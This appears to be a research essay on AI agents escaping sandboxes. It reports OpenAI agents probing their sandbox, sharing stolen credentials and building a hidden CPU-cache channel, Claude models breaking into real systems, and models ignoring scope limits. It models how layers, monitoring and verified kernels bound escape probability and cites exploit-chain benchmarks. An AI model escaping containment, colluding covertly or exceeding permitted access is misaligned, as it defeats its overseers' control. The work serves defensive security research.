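The incident also provides evidence about what makes agents try to escape. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and the benchmark's creators say that some of its tasks may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to probe the sandbox when they were allowed to work longer. More search effort can therefore raise the chance of an escape both by giving the agent more time to find a flaw and by making it more likely to look for one.

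In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for its coding product could cut a model's tendency to attack nearby systems to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level. This does not fix the flaws that make escape possible. It protects against a model that escapes while looking for answers, but less so against one that someone has told to escape.

The simple models also assumed that attackers search independently, but these agents posted flaws, login details and tools where others could find them. On 19 July, agents based on a different research model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access to the package service.

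Sharing discoveries matters much more when an escape takes several of them than when it takes only one, since the first agent to make a single sufficient discovery can escape without help. Suppose an escape takes two discoveries, and each agent has a 1 per cent chance of making each one. If a hundred agents don't communicate, the chance that any of them makes both is about 1 per cent. If they share their discoveries, the chance that the group has both is (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)², or about 40 per cent, an increase that a test of isolated agents would miss.

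Monitoring could have ended the search sooner. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service to exchange messages, but those on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI didn't connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July. It says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack, though staff would still have had to act on the alert to limit the search.

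### Escapes through a wrong setting

OpenAI had another escape on 20 September, after it strengthened its defences. According to DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026), a research model in training was looking for information about a person when it discovered that it could reach an outside chatbot. A misconfiguration of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, allowed this. Monitoring caught the activity within 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours after the first connection. OpenAI paused training for the second time that summer, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the upgrades made after July had not been enough.

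Anthropic's incidents in 2026 also began with a misconfiguration. Between 30 July and 9 September, it disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but the misconfigured test environments were connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The models needed skill to break into the outside systems but almost none to leave the sandbox, because the barrier between it and the internet was missing.

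Models had escaped sandboxes through configuration mistakes before. Marchand and colleagues note that during a security test in 2024, OpenAI's o1 found a misconfigured Docker control interface and used it to read protected files on the host.

Unlike the hard bugs in the long tail, a flaw like this hardly delays an attacker. If there is an open connection, the chance of an escape reaches its maximum almost as soon as the program tries to use it, and a less capable model may do as well as the best one.

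A similar-looking case, from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, didn't involve a sandbox failure. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access so they could download tools, and had told them which systems to leave alone. OpenAI reports that the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the permitted scope, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. Such instructions rely on a model's willingness to obey, so a model that ignores them hasn't escaped a sandbox, though it could do just as much harm as one that has.

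### A search with hundreds of billions of tokens

After the September escape, OpenAI had teams of its strongest models attack its own defences. It told them to reach the internet, cross internal security boundaries and communicate between isolated tasks. It described the results on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. DIGIT reports that the campaign used hundreds of billions of tokens. Two hundred billion would be enough for 80,000 attempts at SandboxEscapeBench's original token limit.

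Agents combined several vulnerabilities to escape from lightweight virtual machines and run code on the host. These machines were supposed to be a stronger barrier than containers, and OpenAI had moved its research agents into them after the July incident. OpenAI has since worked with the maintainers of Kata Containers, gVisor and Docker's open-source code to fix the flaws found during the campaign.

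The agents also found vulnerabilities in almost every remaining service that gave the training systems limited internet access. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication* (2026) lists metrics, logging and authentication services among them, as well as wrong settings that let blocked requests through DNS and firewalls. The campaign uncovered a critical flaw in Brotli, Google's compression library, that had to be fixed in several widely used programming platforms. When a service uses a compression library to process data from a confined program, that library becomes part of the sandbox's trusted base.

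In another test, agents in separate virtual machines exchanged secrets without a network connection or a shared file they could change. Both machines ran on the same chip, so the agents could communicate through the processor's cache, where one machine could affect how quickly the other read its data. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* notes that security researchers had already demonstrated this kind of channel between virtual machines in the cloud. A proof about software alone would not rule out such a channel. DIGIT also mentions channels through shared storage, stored certificates and competition for the processor, and says most were slow and hard to exploit.

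This kind of channel is a more limited failure than the others. It needs a cooperating agent at each end, so an agent can't use it to contact the internet or to read a secret from an agent that isn't cooperating. It still counts as an escape if the sandbox was meant to separate agents, and after July OpenAI had good reason to want them kept apart.

The campaign complements SandboxEscapeBench because its agents searched for flaws that nobody had planted. They found several ways out of a system that a well-funded company had just strengthened, which is strong evidence that the system almost certainly had a way out at that time. The results are weaker evidence of how quickly an ordinary agent would find one, because OpenAI told its agents what to attack and gave some of them source code and technical documents. Some tests also started from the assumption that an agent had already taken over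 a host machine.

### Which parts failed

The next table sorts these failures into four classes. A new bug in the isolation layer is a previously unknown flaw in the software or hardware that separates the program from its host. A known unpatched bug was already public but still present. A flaw in a permitted service lets the program misuse a service that the sandbox allows it to contact. A misconfiguration can be in any part of the system.

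| Case | Part that failed | Class |
|---|---|---|
| o1's security test, 2024 | Docker's control interface | Misconfiguration |
| OpenAI, messages between agents, May 2026 | Shared login for the package service | Misconfiguration |
| OpenAI, internet access, May and July 2026 | Package service | Flaw in a permitted service |
| OpenAI, 9 July 2026 | Virtual machine around the sandbox | Not disclosed |
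| OpenAI, 19 July 2026 | Host's Linux kernel | Known unpatched bug |
| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Network settings | Misconfiguration |
| Dinaburg's first and second escapes | Host's kernel, then flaws still unfixed after updating | Known unpatched bugs |
| Dinaburg's third escape | Virtual machine rebuilt from the latest source | New bugs in the isolation layer |
| OpenAI, 20 September 2026 | DNS filtering | Misconfiguration |
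| OpenAI's campaign, escapes to the host | Lightweight virtual machines | New bugs in the isolation layer |
| OpenAI's campaign, paths to the internet | Metrics, logging and authentication services | Flaws in permitted services |
| OpenAI's campaign, blocked requests let through | DNS and firewall settings | Misconfiguration |
| OpenAI's campaign, communication between agents | Shared processor cache | Isolation layer, but a known type of leak |

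Some of these classifications are debatable. The shared login worked as OpenAI had set it up and became a weakness only because agents used it for something nobody had planned. The cache channel fits none of the four classes exactly, since it comes from how processors normally work and no patch simply removes it.

We can't tell from the table how often each class occurs. Companies disclose the escapes they notice, and nobody has published the number of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong. Also, four rows come from OpenAI's deliberate search of its own systems.

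Even so, in every accidental case where agents reached the internet, they went through a permitted service or a wrong setting. The isolation layers may still have had flaws, because an attacker uses the first way out it finds, and harder flaws can go unnoticed. If an agent finds a flaw in a service at 9 per cent an hour and one in the virtual machine at 1 per cent, nine escapes in ten will go through the service. An owner who fixed only the service would then discover the flaw in the virtual machine, just as Dinaburg discovered more bugs when he removed one set after another.

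The model's hidden set therefore has to include much more than bugs in the kernel or the virtual machine. Suppose, for illustration, that a sandbox has on average 0.05 usable new bugs in its isolation layer, 0.15 known but unpatched ones, 0.6 flaws in permitted services and 0.2 wrong settings. If the counts follow independent Poisson distributions, the means add up to m = 1 and the ceiling is 1 − exp(−1), or 63 per cent. An owner who counted only the new bugs in the isolation layer would put it at 5 per cent.

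By the same calculation, making the isolation layer perfect would lower the ceiling from 63 to 61 per cent, while removing the permitted services would lower it to 33 per cent. OpenAI made the second kind of change when it resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October. It now trains them without live internet access and plans to keep doing so until its safeguards improve, The Hacker News reports.

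## Do more layers and longer exploit chains keep escape unlikely?

Cutting off internet access removes a way out of the sandbox. The more common advice is defence in depth, which means adding barriers so that the attacker needs a longer exploit chain. How much these barriers help depends on whether the attacker can break them one at a time.

Suppose each of three barriers opens with its own secret number between 1 and 100. If the attacker has to enter all three numbers together and learns only whether the whole combination was right, the chances of guessing each number multiply. Each guess at the combination then has a one in a million chance (0.01³) of being right, and the search takes about 500,000 guesses on average. If each barrier opens by itself and stays open, the attacker can finish one before starting on the next, so the efforts add. It needs about 50 guesses on average for each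 barrier, or 150 in total.

Attackers usually defeat software barriers one at a time. RET2 explains that taking over a browser and escaping its sandbox usually require entirely different exploits. The attacker can perfect and test the browser exploit before starting on the sandbox. The blind case is more realistic when the attacker gets only one attempt at a live system and has no copy to practise on.

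### Three layers, one after another

Suppose that each of three layers has a flaw, and that the attacker breaks whichever layer it is working on at a constant rate r. It is still inside after effort E if it has broken none, one or two of them. The chances of these are exp(−rE), rE × exp(−rE) and (rE)²/2 × exp(−rE), so the chance of escape is

P = 1 − exp(−rE) × (1 + rE + (rE)²/2)

When rE is 1, the attacker has spent as much effort as it takes on average to break one layer.

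| rE | Chance of escape, one layer | Chance of escape, three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 63% | 8% |
| 3 | 95% | 58% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 99.7% |

Extra layers protect very well against an attacker who would struggle to break even one layer, but hardly at all against an attacker who breaks each layer easily. With three layers instead of one, an attacker needs 43 times as much effort to reach a 1 per cent chance of escape, about four times as much to reach 50 per cent, and less than twice as much to reach 99 per cent.

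With more layers, the chance of escape also rises more steeply with rE. Raising rE from 0.1 to 1, through ten times the speed or ten times the effort, makes escape about seven times as likely with one layer and about 500 times as likely with three. In the three-layer case, the chance rises from one in 6,500 attempts to one in twelve. Thousands of failed attempts by the slower attacker would therefore give the sandbox's owner little warning of how likely the faster one is to escape.

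For a single layer, doubling the attacker's effort adds at most 25 percentage points to the chance of escape. For three equal layers the limit is 44 points, so the chance can rise more suddenly with a chain than with a set of independent bugs.

Real layers are seldom equally hard to break. If an attacker has a 10 per cent chance per hour of breaking each of two layers and a 0.1 per cent chance per hour of breaking the third, the chain takes 1,020 hours on average, and the hard layer accounts for 1,000 of them. Adding another easy layer would add only ten hours. If capability works as the logistic model suggests, greater skill is also likely to help most against the hard layer.

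### What layers do to the ceiling

We have assumed so far that every layer has a flaw, so a patient enough attacker always gets out. But if even one layer has no usable bug, an exploit chain is impossible, and the layers prevent escape rather than just delay it. If each layer independently has a 50 per cent chance of having no usable bug, the chance of escape is at most 50 per cent with one layer and 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent, with three.

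This is the best argument that good engineering can keep escape unlikely for any attacker, but the ceiling still depends on how many bugs the attacker can use. The next table assumes the number of usable bugs in each layer follows a Poisson distribution.

| Mean number of usable bugs per layer | Ceiling, one layer | Ceiling, three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.09% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 6% |
| 2 | 86% | 65% |
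| 3 | 95% | 86% |

If a weaker attacker can use an average of 0.5 bugs per layer and a more capable one can use 2, the more capable attacker's ceiling is roughly twice as high with one layer and more than ten times as high with three. Adding layers therefore also makes the ceiling rise more steeply with intelligence, whenever extra intelligence makes new bugs usable. The quality of each layer matters more than the number of layers. Two layers bring the ceiling below 1 per cent if the average is 0.1 usable bugs per layer, but it would take about 90 layers if the average were 3.

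### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Multiplying the chances of breaching each layer is valid only if the layers fail independently. Engineers also had to ask whether failures would be independent when they considered running several versions of a critical program side by side, hoping that separate teams would make different mistakes.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this hope fails even if the teams never communicate. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ(x) be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on input x. Two programs by different programmers both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

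(mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the chance that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is zero only if all inputs that occur in use are equally difficult. Otherwise, one program's failure is evidence that the input was hard, which makes it more likely that the other program failed too.

The extra term can be much larger than the first. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a made-up example with five possible inputs. No program fails on the input that accounts for nearly all use, but many programs fail on two of the rare inputs. A single program fails 0.58 per cent of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together about 0.003 per cent of the time, but in this example they do so 0.37 per cent of the time, about 110 times as often.

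For sandboxes, the equivalent of a hard input is anything that weakens several layers at once, such as a careless owner. Suppose that half of all owners are careful and each of their layers has a 10 per cent chance of a usable flaw, while for the other half the chance is 90 per cent. Across all owners, a layer has a usable flaw half the time. But the chance that three layers all have one is (0.1³ + 0.9³)/2, or 36.5 per cent, about three times the 12.5 per cent it would be if flaws in the layers were independent.

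Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, and the variance becomes a covariance between the two patterns. If one method does well where the other does badly, the covariance is negative and the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini doubt that anyone could currently justify assuming this for a real system, but think it reasonable to expect some benefit from using different methods.

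### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption directly. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked independently but used the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. A program entered the study only after it had passed 200 random tests. Each program got a different set of tests so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them.

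This produced 27 programs, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine. Knight and Leveson ran each on the same million random cases and compared its output with that of a trusted program. Of the students' programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, including six that never failed.

At least two programs failed together in 1,255 of the million cases. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, this would have happened in only about 127 cases, a difference of 100 standard deviations. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

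Programs written at different universities failed on the same inputs, so the shared failures did not come from students being taught together. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one of the Irvine programs failed on every one of those cases. Some students had forgotten that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Others assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true with limited precision. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

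Knight and Leveson's own data show a benefit from using multiple versions, and they didn't conclude that the approach is useless. Littlewood and colleagues note in their review of the experiment that groups of three programs that decided by majority vote were on average ten times as reliable as single programs. Some of these groups were less reliable than some single programs. The experiment covered only one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, so the factor of ten between expected and actual joint failures doesn't carry over to other software.

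Unlike these programs, sandbox layers such as a container and a virtual machine do different jobs, so their programmers have fewer opportunities to make the same mistake. But the tests used random inputs, whereas an attacker will look for the rare case in which both layers fail. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't establish independence at the very low failure rates that critical systems need. An owner who multiplies three small probabilities together is therefore assuming an independence that is hard to check, and it becomes harder to check as the product gets smaller.

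AI has revived interest in N-version programming by making extra versions cheap to produce, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes. But if the same model writes every version, there is reason to expect shared mistakes.

### Shared kernels, processors and passwords

Similar mistakes are a subtle reason for layers to fail together. A more direct one is that the layers may all depend on the same part. Let s be the chance that the shared part has a flaw that defeats every layer at once, and q the chance that any one of k layers has a usable flaw of its own. The ceiling is then

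s + (1 − s) × qᵏ

With q at 50 per cent and three layers, a 10 per cent chance of a flaw in the shared part raises the ceiling from 12.5 to 21 per cent. With ten layers the ceiling is still just above 10 per cent, and adding more layers cannot bring it below 10 per cent.

The kernel is often that part. In *The Sandbox Roulette*, Wojtczuk and Kashyap demonstrated this on two commercial Windows sandboxes that worked by adding their own checks to the kernel. A single kernel exploit defeated both, because code running in the kernel has the same privileges as the checks.

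Wojtczuk and Kashyap also looked at Chrome. A sandboxed page still needs fonts, and the Windows kernel of the time read font files itself. Just opening a malicious page could therefore crash the whole machine. A flaw like this could also give an attacker control without taking over the browser process first, which removes a step from the exploit chain. They add that such an attack is much more likely to work if the attacker can already run code inside the sandbox, as an AI agent can. They counted 25 published vulnerabilities in the Windows kernel in 2012, and another 30 in its graphics component in February 2013 alone.

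Running the container in a virtual machine gives it a separate kernel, but both layers usually run on the same processor, so a Spectre-type leak can cross both. Removing this dependence on a shared processor requires separate hardware.

Layers that have no code in common can still fail together if they share passwords or keys. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, consider an attacker who wants to break into several servers. If each server has its own well-chosen key, the attacker's work grows in proportion to the number of servers. If they all have the same defect, the extra servers add almost no work. If an administrator uses the same credentials for the container system, the virtual machine host and the firewall, anyone who steals them can get past all three. The package service that OpenAI's agents exploited in 2026 was also a shared part.

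Littlewood and Strigini recommend choosing each layer to be especially strong against the attacks most likely to get through the others. So if a container shares its host's kernel, a second layer that also depends on that kernel being secure is a poor choice, however good it is in other ways.

### Many possible chains

The chance of an escape depends on how many exploit chains are possible as well as how unlikely each one is, though people often consider only how unlikely a single chain looks. Suppose that each of three layers has ten places where a flaw might be, and each place has a 10 per cent chance of containing one. Any particular chain of three flaws has a 0.1 per cent chance of existing, but there are 1,000 possible chains and the attacker needs only one.

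For at least one of the 1,000 chains to exist, each of the three layers must have at least one flaw. A layer has one with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent, and all three do with probability 0.65³, or about 28 per cent. This is nearly 300 times the chance for a single chain. Treating the chains as independent would give 63 per cent, which is too high because many chains share a link and they all fail if any layer has no flaw.

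Mozilla says that browser attackers try to combine bugs in the code that draws pages with bugs in the sandbox, and that none of its layers is bulletproof. If a browser has 20 usable bugs in its drawing code and five in its sandbox, an attacker can pair them into 100 chains, and fixing one bug in the drawing code leaves 95. To break every chain, the defender has to remove all the usable bugs from one layer.

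Some routes avoid the layers altogether, as the permitted services did in OpenAI's escapes, and further layers around the program don't block them.

New layers can also create such routes. A forum post, *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, points out that more components give attackers more interactions to exploit and make the defences as a whole harder to reason about. Suppose that each layer halves the ceiling of the chain but has a 2 per cent chance of introducing a direct way out. The overall ceiling falls from 51 per cent with one layer to about 12 per cent with five, then rises to 18 per cent with ten. The 2 per cent is only an illustration, but with any figure above zero, another layer will eventually do more harm than good.

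### A limit on the number of tries

Detection limits how many tries the attacker gets, though it doesn't remove any flaws. If each try works with probability p and detection stops the attack after n tries, the chance of escape is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance that one try works | 5 tries | 100 tries | Unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 100% |
| 1% | 5% | 63% | 100% |
| 10% | 41% | Nearly 100% | 100% |
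| 50% | 97% | Nearly 100% | 100% |

Without a limit, every attacker in the table eventually escapes. With a limit of five, the chance of escape levels off at a value that depends on p. The limit protects against persistence more than against skill, since it barely affects an attacker whose exploits work half the time.

Detection also changes what layers do. Suppose that the attacker breaks each layer at rate r and that, at any moment before it escapes, the guard catches it at rate d. As with the crashes in the container tests, it gets through one layer before being caught with probability r/(r + d). It has to win this race at every layer, so for three layers the chance is

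(r/(r + d))³

The chances multiply again, even though every layer has a flaw and the attacker breaks them one at a time.

| Attacker's speed compared with the guard's | One layer | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth as fast | 9% | 0.08% |
| Equally fast | 50% | 12.5% |
| 10 times as fast | 91% | 75% |
| 100 times as fast | 99% | 97% |

Layers and monitoring therefore work much better together than either does alone, provided the response to an alarm comes before the attacker gets through the remaining layers. If staff take an hour to respond, an attacker that breaks each layer in a minute escapes before anyone reacts. Automatic shutdown helps because it doesn't depend on staff responding.

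The limit applies only to tries the guard can detect. Much sandbox software is open source, so an attacker with enough resources can practise on its own copy without limit and use only the finished exploit on the real system. A confined agent may be able to do some of this inside its own container, although it can't copy the host's exact settings if it can't read them. A limit on tries helps most when the owner's configuration is hard to reproduce.

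Guards can also fail together. Littlewood and Strigini apply the theory of coincident failure to systems that detect intrusions. Suppose that two detectors each miss 10 per cent of attacks. If they miss them independently, only 1 per cent of attacks get past both. If both miss the same novel kind of attack and catch everything else, 10 per cent still get through. Littlewood and Strigini therefore advise owners to choose detectors whose weaknesses differ, and to measure each one separately for each type of attack, because an average detection rate doesn't show which types a detector misses. An intelligent attacker makes the problem worse by preferring the kinds of attack that both detectors miss.

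### How far AI models get along the chain

Until recently, the skill needed to build a long exploit chain was itself a strong protection. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how much of that skill AI models have. It tested nine models on 41 known bugs in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. For each bug, the model received a description and the fix, so it didn't have to find the bug itself. It had three runs per bug and 300 turns per run, with each turn consisting of some reasoning and one action.

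V8 has its own internal sandbox, which is meant to stop a memory error in V8 from affecting the rest of the browser's process. The benchmark divides an attack into stages, and in the last stage the model runs its own code outside that sandbox. The code would still be inside the operating system's sandbox around the process. The next table shows, for five of the nine models, the number of bugs out of 41 on which the model reached each stage in at least one run.

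| Model | Reached the faulty code | Triggered the bug | Gained some control inside the V8 sandbox | Got past the V8 sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between models widens along the exploit chain, as the calculation for three layers predicts. Mythos Preview triggered about one and a half times as many bugs as Opus 4.7 and gained some control on nearly three times as many. It got past the barrier on 21, and Opus on none. A test that counted only crashes would have made the two models look fairly similar.

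Most of the weaker models' failures don't seem to come simply from too little effort. Lee and Brumley found that failed runs stopped with widely varying amounts of budget left and didn't cluster at 300 turns. Encouragement from the software running the test raised the number of bugs on which GPT-5.5 gained some control from 13 to 22, but got it past the barrier on only one. With OpenAI's own coding tool, GPT-5.5 ran its own code on one bug, at a cost of about $18. These results suggest that getting past the barrier required an ability these models mostly lacked, though a test with far more than 300 turns would be better evidence.

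The barrier slowed Mythos Preview. It gained control inside the sandbox on 35 bugs but failed to get out on 14 of them, or 40 per cent. Lee and Brumley write that it met no boundary, but they base this on the 21 bugs where it had already got past the sandbox. It went on to run its own code outside the sandbox on 18 of those 21. In the runs that got that far, it first reached the faulty code after 63 turns on average, gained control inside the sandbox after 139 and got past it after 206. The effort at each stage added to the total, as it does when an attacker can keep what it has gained.

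The kernel results are similar. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) tested coding agents on 45 tasks based on 40 known vulnerabilities in the Linux and Windows kernels. It reports that the agents could reach the bugs and crash the system, but failed at the next stage, turning the crash into a controlled change to the kernel's memory.

Models do better when some of the barriers are missing. Mythos Preview built working exploits in 72.4 per cent of its attempts on Firefox's JavaScript engine and got partway to control in another 11.6 per cent, Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic's latest AI model identifies thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities*. According to the kernel study, this test ran without the browser's usual defences. In ExploitBench, with V8's defences switched on, the same model succeeded on 44 per cent of the bugs. The two tests used different browsers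 and bugs, so the defences may account for only part of the difference.

Benchmarks can also understate the danger, because they usually test one route at a time. *ExploitGym* (2026), the benchmark that OpenAI's agents were working on when they escaped, counts a success only if the model used the intended vulnerability. A model that uses an easier one instead fails the task, even though it would have escaped a real sandbox.

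None of these success rates covers a complete chain out of a browser, but Anthropic has described one in which Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities to get past both the browser's own sandbox and the operating system's. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts failed, so the example shows only that the model can build a chain of four. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the model can also turn a single newly disclosed flaw into a working exploit in hours, a task that used to take weeks.

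Human experts can't reliably judge which exploit chains are too hard. In one ExploitBench case, Mythos Preview carried out an attack that Lee and the person who wrote an earlier exploit for the same bug had privately discussed and rejected as too complex to work reliably.

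## Can a small or proved trusted base hold against any attacker?

Adding layers lowers the maximum chance of escape only if each layer has few usable bugs, so the builders of a sandbox need to make at least one layer with very few bugs. They can write less code, which leaves fewer places for a mistake, or prove that the code does exactly what it should.

### Counting lines of code

If bugs occur at a steady rate per line, the expected number of usable bugs in a trusted base is

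m = L × d × u

where L is the size in thousands of lines, d is the number of faults per thousand lines, and u is the share of faults that the attacker can use to escape. As before, the chance of having no usable bug is exp(−m).

*The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) cites estimates of d from 0.5 in the best case to 6 on average. The share of errors that affect security, u, is harder to estimate, and studies cited by Härtig and colleagues put it at 1 to 12 per cent. The optimistic estimate in the next table therefore uses a d of 0.5 and a u of 1 per cent, and the pessimistic one uses a d of 6 and a u of 12 per cent.

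This section compares Linux, Firecracker and seL4. Linux is a general-purpose kernel that had 26 million lines of code in 2018. Firecracker is a microVM monitor, a program that runs virtual machines with as few simulated devices as possible. Amazon built it to keep its cloud customers' programs apart. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) put it at about 50,000 lines in *Firecracker*, against more than 1.4 million for QEMU, a common general-purpose monitor. seL4 is a microkernel of about 9,000 lines. A microkernel does only what needs full control of the hardware and leaves drivers, file systems and networking to ordinary processes.

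| System | Lines | Expected usable bugs, optimistic | Chance of none, optimistic | Chance of none, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 26 million | 130 | Practically 0% | Practically 0% |
| Firecracker alone | 50,000 | 0.25 | 78% | Practically 0% |
| seL4, if nobody had proved it correct | 9,000 | 0.045 | 96% | 0.2% |

Linux has no realistic chance of being free of usable bugs on either estimate. The table overstates the number of usable bugs a little, because much of Linux's code is drivers that a given machine never loads. But even if a confined program could reach only 5 per cent of the lines, the optimistic estimate would still give 6.5 usable bugs and a 0.15 per cent chance of none.

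By the optimistic estimate, a trusted base can have only 2,000 lines of code if it is to have a 99 per cent chance of containing no usable bug. Kernels that small have existed. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) describes Kit, the first kernel whose program researchers directly verified. Kit had about 300 lines of machine language and ran on an imaginary computer.

### Is the density constant?

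The weak point of this arithmetic is the assumption that all code is equally buggy. Biggs and colleagues think kernel code is too complex to be near the bottom of the range. Firecracker is written in Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that attackers exploit in C programs, so it may have fewer usable bugs than a C program of the same size. The builders of a small program also removed the code they could do without, so what remains isn't a random sample of a larger program and may be the hardest part to get right.

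The density also depends on the attacker, because u is the share of faults that this attacker can use. If a more capable attacker could use ten times as many faults as the optimistic estimate allows, the chance that seL4's code is clean would fall from 96 to 64 per cent, and Firecracker's from 78 to 8 per cent. If every fault were usable, even seL4's chance would be about 1 per cent. A small trusted base therefore delays the rise in the ceiling as attackers become more intelligent, but doesn't stop it.

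### The code below the monitor

Firecracker's trusted base includes its own 50,000 lines and KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines, which Agache and colleagues put at another 120,000 lines. Including KVM lowers the optimistic estimate of the chance of having no usable bug from 78 to 43 per cent. The monitor also relies on the host kernel to read files and send packets, so some of the kernel's millions of other lines are part of the trusted base too. Firecracker limits this dependence by allowing the monitor to make only a short list of requests to the kernel.

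gVisor's documentation warns against judging a virtual machine by its monitor alone, because some of the code that simulates devices runs inside the host kernel for speed. Shortening the list of permitted requests also doesn't protect against flaws that a confined program can exploit without making a request to the kernel. One processor-related flaw, POPSS, required only that the attacker run its own instructions, and it affected the Xen hypervisor as well as ordinary kernels.

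A fair comparison must also count the code for the same functions in each system. The seL4 kernel is small partly because it leaves out functions that most programs need. If a sandbox uses seL4 but gives the program a network connection through a driver and a network server, that code is part of the trusted base for anything the network could expose.

### Would a microkernel have stopped past exploits?

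The benefit of moving code out of the kernel depends on what bugs in that code can still do afterwards. Biggs and colleagues took all 115 Linux vulnerabilities rated critical as of late 2017 and asked how each would have affected a hypothetical microkernel-based system with the same functions. They considered the effect on a bug-free application that needs the network, stored files and a display. Two of the researchers rated every vulnerability separately, and the third settled disagreements. Three vulnerabilities had too little information to rate.

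| Effect of the change in design | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminated by any microkernel | 33 | 29% |
| Eliminated only if the microkernel is proved correct | 12 | 11% |
| Attacker could only deny a service | 19 | 17% |
| Attacker could still read or alter some data | 43 | 38% |
| Unaffected | 5 | 4% |

One of the eliminated vulnerabilities was in a driver for wireless USB devices. A crafted packet could make the driver overwrite the kernel's memory, because in Linux it runs inside the kernel. On a microkernel, it would run as a process that could do little more than talk to the Wi-Fi server. In another flaw, the kernel mishandled memory permissions and gave an application full privileges. Moving code out of the kernel wouldn't have prevented this, because every kernel has to manage memory permissions, so a proof would have been necessary.

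One unaffected flaw was in a phone's touchscreen driver. The driver needed a connection that also let an attacker replace the phone's startup software and so take control before the kernel was running.

Biggs and colleagues stress that 96 per cent of the vulnerabilities would no longer be critical and that a proved microkernel would eliminate 40 per cent. For a sandbox, the useful figure is the 57 per cent that would give no escape, since denying a service isn't an escape. The other 43 per cent could still let an attacker read or change something. If latent bugs follow the same pattern, the change would reduce a mean of 3 usable bugs to about 1.3 and the ceiling on the chance of escape from 95 to 72 per cent. A base with 130 usable bugs would still have 56, so its ceiling would barely change.

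An owner could do better than this by sharing fewer services among programs. In a microkernel system, a compromised file server endangers only the programs that depend on it. If the confined program has its own file server, a flaw in that server exposes nothing else, and many of the 43 partly mitigated vulnerabilities would no longer allow an escape.

The study probably makes microkernels look somewhat better than they are. Heiser is one of seL4's creators, and the system assessed was hypothetical, with every service properly isolated and every application designed to distrust the services it used. The sample also represents attacks by a remote attacker better than attacks by a confined program, because flaws that can be exploited over a network get higher severity scores. Still, 12 of the flaws were in work that only a kernel can do, so removing them takes proof rather than a smaller kernel.

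### What the seL4 proofs establish

A formal proof of a program is a mathematical argument, checked by a computer, that the program always meets a precise specification. The proof covers every input, including those that no test has tried.

The central seL4 proof establishes functional correctness, meaning that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows for each request in each state. This also rules out buffer overflows and several other common kinds of error. For some processors, a further proof shows that the compiled machine code behaves like the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

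Security proofs build on this to show that a program can't change data without permission (integrity), interfere with other programs' access to resources (availability) or learn information without permission (confidentiality). In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the proofs, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors.

These theorems hold for every program that runs on the kernel. A superintelligent program can make only the same requests as any other program, and the proof covers the kernel's response to each. So within what the theorems cover, m is zero for every c.

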